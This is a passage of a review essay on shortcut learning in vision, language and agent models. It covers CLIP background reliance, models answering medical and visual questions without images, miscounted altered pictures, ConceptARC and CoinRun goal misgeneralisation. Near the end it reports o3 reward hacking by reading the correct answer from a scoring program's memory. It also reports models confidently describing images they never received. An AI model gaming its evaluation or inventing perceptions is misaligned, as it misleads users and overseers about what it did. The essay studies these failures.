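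The ImageNet-trained networks had smaller drops than CLIP models of similar accuracy, but this doesn't mean they are more robust in general, because Wang and colleagues selected backgrounds on which a CLIP model did poorly. Similarly, ImageNet-A consists of pictures that an ImageNet-trained network got wrong. Each kind of network does relatively well on a test designed to be hard for the other. CLIP avoids at least some of ImageNet's spurious correlations but relies on others that are common on the web.

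### How much of the drop comes from the background

The photographs in the easy and hard groups differ in more than their backgrounds. For example, a flamingo in the sky is flying, while one in water is usually standing. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to identify which errors the background caused. They group parts of a picture that CLIP represents similarly into regions, prevent the model from using each region in turn, and measure how much this weakens the match between the picture and CLIP's answer. If the most important regions lie mostly outside the animal, they attribute the error to the background.

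On CounterAnimal, one CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or 2.0% and 3.4% of all pictures in each group. Background errors therefore account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the groups. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

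This shows that Wang and colleagues' accuracy drops are too large to measure background reliance, but the method probably underestimates that reliance. Suppose a model can't quite tell two similar birds apart and usually decides by the water around them. When the water is missing, it has to rely on the bird alone and picks the wrong species. The method would attribute this error to the bird, even though the model failed because its shortcut was unavailable.

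*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports a middle position. It uses masks to isolate the animal before CLIP classifies it. For two large CLIP models, this left gaps of about 10% and 6% between the groups nearly unchanged, so something other than the background must account for most of the gap in these models.

Agarwal and colleagues also made their own test, COVAR, by using an image editor to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They then changed the objects' size, angle and position. Three of the models they tested were trained on the same 2 billion LAION images, so comparing them isolates the effect of model size fairly well.

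| CLIP model | Accuracy on new backgrounds | Background-driven share of errors | Same share with small objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L | 59.7% | 16.9% | 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 60.2% | 16.4% | 33.8% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.6% | 17.8% | 32.7% |

Larger models were slightly more accurate, but the background drove about the same share of their errors as it did for smaller ones. Shrinking the object roughly doubled that share for every model. Agarwal and colleagues recommend curated data over size, but their figures only partly support this. ViT-L did a little better when trained on DataComp than on LAION, but the background drove a larger share of errors in a smaller DataComp model than in OpenAI's model of the same kind (23.6% against 14.0%).

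Larger models have a clearer advantage on a different measure. *From What to How* (2025) tested how well CLIP models separate pictures of a class from pictures that contain only a misleading cue, including 50 cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet. Larger models were consistently better at this. The study also found errors that an ordinary image classifier can't make, such as confusing a construction crane with the bird. Models that learn from captions can be confused by ambiguous words and misled in new ways by writing in a picture.

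### Recognising broken outlines

People can recognise a drawing of a pan even when most of the line is missing. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 networks. They turned pictures of everyday objects into outlines made of either short line segments that followed the outline or dots, which have no direction. The number of fragments ranged from 12% to 100% of the maximum. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 12 categories, so guessing would score about 8%.

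The researchers tested the networks in two ways. In one test, some networks classified pictures using the ImageNet labels from their training. In the other, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's features, using 120 fragmented pictures. The table shows accuracies from the researchers' fitted curves for people and for 528 existing networks.

| Fragments shown | People | Networks with a new classifier | Networks without one |
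| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

Only networks trained on about 5 billion pictures came close to human accuracy. Across all 1,038 networks, training set size correlated with accuracy at 0.81 and accounted for about 66% of the variation. Computation per picture correlated at 0.33 and accounted for about 11%, and architecture mattered little. Without any extra training, GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model that handles both text and pictures, did nearly as well as people.

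Networks trained on more pictures also gained more from line segments than from dots, as people did. This suggests that the networks joined the segments into a contour. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that networks can learn this ability from enough data and don't need it built in.

The study seriously challenges the view that more data doesn't change how networks recognize objects. But its findings are mainly observational, as Lonnqvist and colleagues acknowledge, and a correlation across existing networks can't show that the number of pictures was the cause. The largest collections come from the web and may contain more drawings and partly hidden objects than ImageNet does. Teams that train on these collections also tend to use larger networks and different training methods. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained 514 networks themselves to fill gaps in the comparison, but most of these were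 small, so the near-human results depend on networks that other teams trained using their own methods.

One of their experiments suggests that choosing the right training pictures can partly make up for having fewer of them. A small ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet plus fragmented pictures got better at recognising fragmented objects, and its shape bias was higher than that of the network trained on stylised pictures. Its accuracy on ordinary colour pictures fell slightly. The network learned to join up an outline without billions of pictures, but because it was trained on similar fragments, this doesn't show that it gained the broader abilities of the largest networks.

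### Rare counterexamples in language

Pretraining helps language models for a reason that Sagawa and colleagues' theory of memorisation does not cover. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) asked why pretrained models such as BERT did better than earlier models when a spurious correlation failed. They studied natural language inference and paraphrase identification, in which a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The pretrained models had learned a more general rule from the few counterexamples to the correlation in their training data. When counterexamples were very scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

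A large network can thus either store an exception as an isolated case or use it to correct its rule. Pretraining makes correction more likely, presumably because the model already has features that describe what the exceptions have in common. A model with features that encode some grammar can learn more from MultiNLI's 261 exceptions to the word-overlap rule than one that starts from random weights, but it still needs those exceptions to correct the rule.

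Tu and colleagues also trained models on related tasks at the same time. This improved results on the difficult examples without lowering ordinary accuracy, mainly because the models generalised better from the rare cases. The finding qualifies the 2020 expectation, because more data from the same source contains more counterexamples, and a model that generalises well may need only a certain number of them.

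Pham and colleagues' tests of BERT are consistent with this, since larger pretrained versions did better on the worst group in MultiNLI. Newer language models show a less regular pattern. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data with either 10% or 90% spurious correlation. The table shows accuracy on one instruction-following task after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

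| Level of spurious correlation | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 37.4% | 40.4% | 42.4% |
| 90% | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |

The largest model was the most accurate at both levels of spurious correlation, but it also lost the most accuracy at the stronger level, 4.2 points compared with 1.6 for the smallest. The ranking changed with other training methods. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers at the 90% level, the largest model did worst, scoring 31.4% against 33.8% for the smallest. After training on single answers labeled good or bad, the smallest model scored 45.0% and the largest 41.6%. These differences are small and come from a single artificial task. The smallest model also belongs to a newer Llama release than the other two, so even in this series the models differ in more than parameter count.

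## Shortcuts in current language models and agents

The best AI models of late 2026 do advanced mathematics but still fail some questions that a child could answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It also reports that leading models miscount coffee mugs in a picture.

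A wrong answer to an easy question doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut. A model asked about mugs in an image, for example, may have failed to make them out. The evidence for a shortcut is strong when a misleading cue predicts the specific wrong answer, and stronger when removing the cue also removes the error.

### Medical questions without the pictures

Many current models are multimodal, meaning they accept pictures as well as text. Researchers leave out the picture to test whether such a model needs it. This resembles the hypothesis-only tests of language datasets, except that researchers usually test the finished model instead of training a new one on the partial input.

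Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, ran this test at Microsoft on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Each question briefly describes a patient and includes at least one image, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. They also selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Guessing would score 20% on these.

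| Model | JAMA, with and without image | NEJM, with and without image | 175 image-dependent questions, with and without image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 86.6%, 82.9% | 80.9%, 67.6% | 66.3%, 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8%, 74.9% | 80.0%, 65.0% | 67.4%, 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8%, 82.7% | 80.9%, 67.0% | 61.7%, 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9%, 68.9% | 66.9%, 37.3% | 46.3%, 3.4% |

The JAMA scores are not very worrying, because a patient's age and symptoms are legitimate evidence and a good doctor could also answer many of these questions from the description. The scores on the 175 image-dependent questions are more worrying, because the text of those questions is often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-4o's 3.4% is arguably the best result in that column, since the model mostly refused to answer.

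To find out where the other models got their extra points, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more options, reaching 20% when they had replaced all four. With the image, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong answers become easier to rule out. So the cue was in the original options. The wrong answers may have given the right one away, or the options may have helped the model recognise a question from its training data, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

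In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that fitted a different answer option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers regard this as evidence of brittle associations between images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers and got nearly all the altered questions wrong, so both models were using the image much of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read.

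### Descriptions of images that don't exist

Some models answer questions about a missing image and even describe it. For *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures in 20 subject areas and sent them, with no picture attached, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, without mentioning that anything was missing. When the prompts included extra instructions that evaluators often add, the rate for most models was 90% to 100%.

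The invented details included licence plates and expiry dates. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, without supplying any images. It named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result, and some were emergencies, such as a type of heart attack. A patient whose photograph of a mole fails to upload could therefore get a diagnosis of melanoma instead of an error message.

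Asadi and colleagues then measured how much of their accuracy four models kept on six benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% on average, and between 60% and 99% depending on the benchmark. Lucky guesses inflate these ratios. For example, one benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 75% with the images would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random.

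MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, has five options per question, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% without the images and 61.5% with them. The text alone therefore brought the model about 24 points above chance, and the images added about 18 more. Even after accounting for guessing, this is a poor result for a benchmark meant to test vision.

The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a very large benchmark of chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is excellent evidence that the benchmark's text contains cues to the answers, but weaker evidence about the other models, which may not use the same cues. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, because the model had trained on more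 than half a million of the benchmark's questions and the radiologists had not.

Benchmark makers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this, GPT-5.1's accuracy was lower than when they left the image out without telling the model, so this kind of screening will miss some of those questions. They suspect that a model that proceeds as if it had an image draws on cues that it doesn't use when told to guess. *Mirage Probes* (2026) followed this up and found a detectable signature in models' internal activity when they describe images they were not given. The signature separates into two mechanisms.

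Their own remedy is to delete every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without its image. This left only 23% of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1's score on the remainder was 15.4%, below chance. The deletion is too aggressive to give a fair estimate of visual ability. If three models guessed at random and independently among five options, at least one would be right on

$$1 - 0.8^3 = 48.8\%$$

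of the questions, so nearly half the benchmark would go even if its text contained no cues at all. The questions left over are also likely to be harder than average, a problem that Gururangan's "hard" examples had too. Asadi and colleagues themselves recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare models with each other.

### Animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when a picture contradicts the easy answer, which a no-image test can't show. They altered pictures of familiar things by adding a third leg to birds, a fifth leg to mammals, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and an extra row to a chessboard. They then asked five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

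On the unaltered pictures, every model answered every question correctly. The table shows average accuracy on the test pictures.

| What the models had to judge | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Legs of animals | 2.1% |
| Points, stripes and other parts of logos | 6.1% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% |
| Pieces on a chessboard | 26.3% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% |
| Marks in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% |
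| Optical illusions, original and altered (yes or no) | 50.9% |

Vo and colleagues report an overall average of 17%. Without the optical illusions, where guessing would score 50%, it is about 11%.

About 76% of all answers were correct for the familiar version of the picture, not the altered one, such as four legs for a five-legged puma. A model that was just bad at counting would have answered three or six fairly often. The researchers invented the patterned grids, so there was no familiar answer to recall, but more than half of the wrong answers matched the surrounding pattern. The misleading cue can therefore come from the picture itself as well as from training.

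The researchers next removed the background or changed it so much that the object no longer looked like part of the familiar thing. We can use their averages to split the errors into two kinds.

| | Correct | Familiar or expected answer | Other wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With background | 17.1% | 75.7% | 7.3% |
| Without background | 38.1% | 35.1% | 26.7% |

Removing the cue reduced the share of familiar answers by about 41 points. Roughly half of that drop went to correct answers and the other half to different mistakes. The models were taking a shortcut, but it hid a perceptual limit that would have made many of them miscount anyway.

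For leg counting, perception seems to be less of a problem. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image encoders, and it got the leg counts right 95% of the time. Earlier work similarly found that networks trained on Waterbirds contained good features for birds but classified images by the background. The leg-counting test needs access to a model's internals, which OpenAI and Google don't publish for their best models, so it is only indirect evidence about o3 or Gemini.

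Asking the models to check their answers or showing them examples of five-legged pumas barely helped. More reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some of the questions, but beyond that point longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures are hard for people too.

Vo and colleagues got similarly poor results when they added GPT-5 and Grok-4. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a different set of edited pictures. On counting questions, its accuracy was 93.2% for the originals and 15.1% for the edited versions. On the edited versions, it gave the answer suggested by prior knowledge 84.5% of the time and made other mistakes only 0.4% of the time. But it answered 85.1% correctly on edited pictures from industry, so the shortcut isn't equally strong everywhere. *CounterCount* (2026), which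 has 554 pairs of original and edited pictures, also separates answers that give the familiar count from other errors. This should become standard, because a single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error.

GPT-5 is more than a year old. These results show that models with strong reasoning skills still used the shortcut, but they don't establish whether GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from November 2026, does too.

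### Easy questions, sixteen times over

Kelly and colleagues tested newer models for a different weakness. Their benchmark has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions of the same task. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on all four attempts.

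The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the top scorer, with 92.4%. If a model had a 97% chance of being right each time, and its errors were independent, it would pass

$$0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$$

of the families. The real figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in certain families. Yet the same five models passed 100% of families when one correct attempt per question was enough. They could do every task, just not every time.

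Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. These included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%), according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

Most of these visual errors are probably not shortcuts. A model has no familiar number of steaming coffee mugs or usual sequence of neon-sign colours to fall back on. A shortcut also tends to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, as it did for the five-legged animals, whereas the best models here fail on some attempts and succeed on others. That looks more like unreliable perception, or losing track halfway through a list. Some of the text questions are better candidates. Thirteen families require a model to follow an instruction that goes against its natural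 way of answering, so answering out of habit produces a predictable wrong answer.

This division is a judgement based on the kinds of question, since the benchmark wasn't built to measure it. Settling it would require giving each question a tempting wrong answer and counting how often models choose it. The 73% also shouldn't be taken as a rate for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five recent models had failed, and more than half of the final questions include a picture.

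Models make errors that look more like shortcuts on another recent benchmark. In one example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), people stand around a small aircraft in a hangar. Its open access panels show that they are crew, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered "visitors" on all three attempts. The models may associate people around a parked plane with an air show. Nobody has confirmed this by closing the panels or changing the hangar, and Elorian chose the example for display, so it can't be used to estimate how common such errors are.

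### Right answers from the wrong rule

In the early 2020s, researchers often tested for shortcuts in reasoning by changing the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. Language models often did worse on the changed versions, which suggested that they had learned familiar problems rather than the arithmetic. This test is no longer useful for the best models. Only 3 of Kelly's 136 families are about general arithmetic, probably because models now seldom fail such questions.

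Familiar wording still raised scores in more recent tests of knowledge. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. On average, six models scored 7.0 points lower overall and 19.8 points lower in both law and ethics. The exam has been public for years, so the models' training data probably included many of its questions. Recognising a question's wording is a shortcut because it fails when the question is reworded. But rewording a legal question can also make it vaguer, which may explain part of the drop in law.

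People have similar trouble with small changes in wording. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed one word in everyday problems about cause and effect so that the correct answer changed too. In one, the correct answer was that the soup would get colder, but both people and models tended to get it wrong. People's accuracy was moderately consistent when they saw the problems again (a correlation of 0.60), so inattention can't explain all their mistakes. A model's failure on a reworded problem therefore doesn't by itself show that it reasons differently from a person.

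Abstract puzzles make it easier to examine the rule a solver uses. In the ConceptARC puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. Suppose the top object in every example is red. "Keep the top object" and "keep the red object" would then both fit the examples, and both would give the right answer if the test grid also had a red object at the top.

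*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 state their rule in words as well as produce the grid. The researchers then judged by hand whether each rule, from models and people alike, was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the examples, or wrong. When the grids were given as text, the best models produced correct grids about as often as people, but their rules relied on surface features more often. When the grids were given as pictures, the models' accuracy fell sharply, although many of their rules were still the intended ones. Accuracy therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the puzzles when the grids were text and underestimated it when they were pictures.

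A model's stated rule is imperfect evidence of how it solved a puzzle, since it can state a rule that it didn't use, just as it can describe an X-ray that it never received. Testing each puzzle on more grids provides a check that doesn't depend on the stated rule. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

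If a model either applied the right rule perfectly or had no useful rule, the share of puzzles with all ten grids correct would be close to its average accuracy. The large gap means that on many puzzles a model got some grids right and others wrong. An unintended rule would produce this pattern, because it works only when the surface feature happens to match the correct answer. Errors in applying the right rule would also produce it, since one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. Scores were highest for puzzles about the centre of a grid (83.3% for the same model) and low for counting (33.3%), which suggests that such errors are at least part of the problem.

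Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations of the puzzles. Representations of puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, clustered together even when the puzzles' rules were quite different. They clustered much less by the concepts the designers had used to sort the puzzles, such as "inside and outside". The models had therefore formed abstractions that apply across many puzzles, but these were not mainly the designers' concepts. The tests covered only models with public parameters, so they don't show how well the strongest commercial models would do.

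### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong cue and act on it skilfully. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places.

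The agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. This is the stars-and-moons task in another form, because "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned exactly the same reward on every training level. The difference is that the agent's skills carried over to the new levels, but it used them to reach the wrong place. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

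An average score can hide the problem here as well. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%. The coin is often on the way, and the standard agent's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding lava and monsters, so its score does not show that it was looking for coins.

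Varying the training levels largely solves the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training. The resulting agent found coins throughout the level, including in places where none had appeared during training. This is one of the clearest results in favour of the dataset-design explanation, because a modest change to the levels was enough without changing the learning method. It also counts against the idea that training must cover every condition. However, the researchers already knew which cue to break, and a video game has far fewer possible spurious cues than a hospital or an office.

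Geirhos and colleagues counted reward hacking as a kind of shortcut learning. The two overlap, but distinguishing them is useful. In CoinRun, the reward was correct. An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing for it, so a test with moved coins exposes the failure as a low score. In reward hacking, the reward or test is flawed, so the failure earns a high score. More varied levels won't help if the scoring program has a loophole in all of them.

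A language model may also recognise that it is exploiting a loophole, whereas nothing suggests that the CoinRun agent represented the coin as its real task and went elsewhere anyway. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in its June 2025 post "Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking" that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such a strategy matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

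The answers show that the model could tell the intended task from the loophole when asked, though they don't prove what it represented while it was working. Better training examples of the intended task would therefore do little to stop it from using the loophole. Developers would have to fix the scoring or change what the model does when it finds a flaw.
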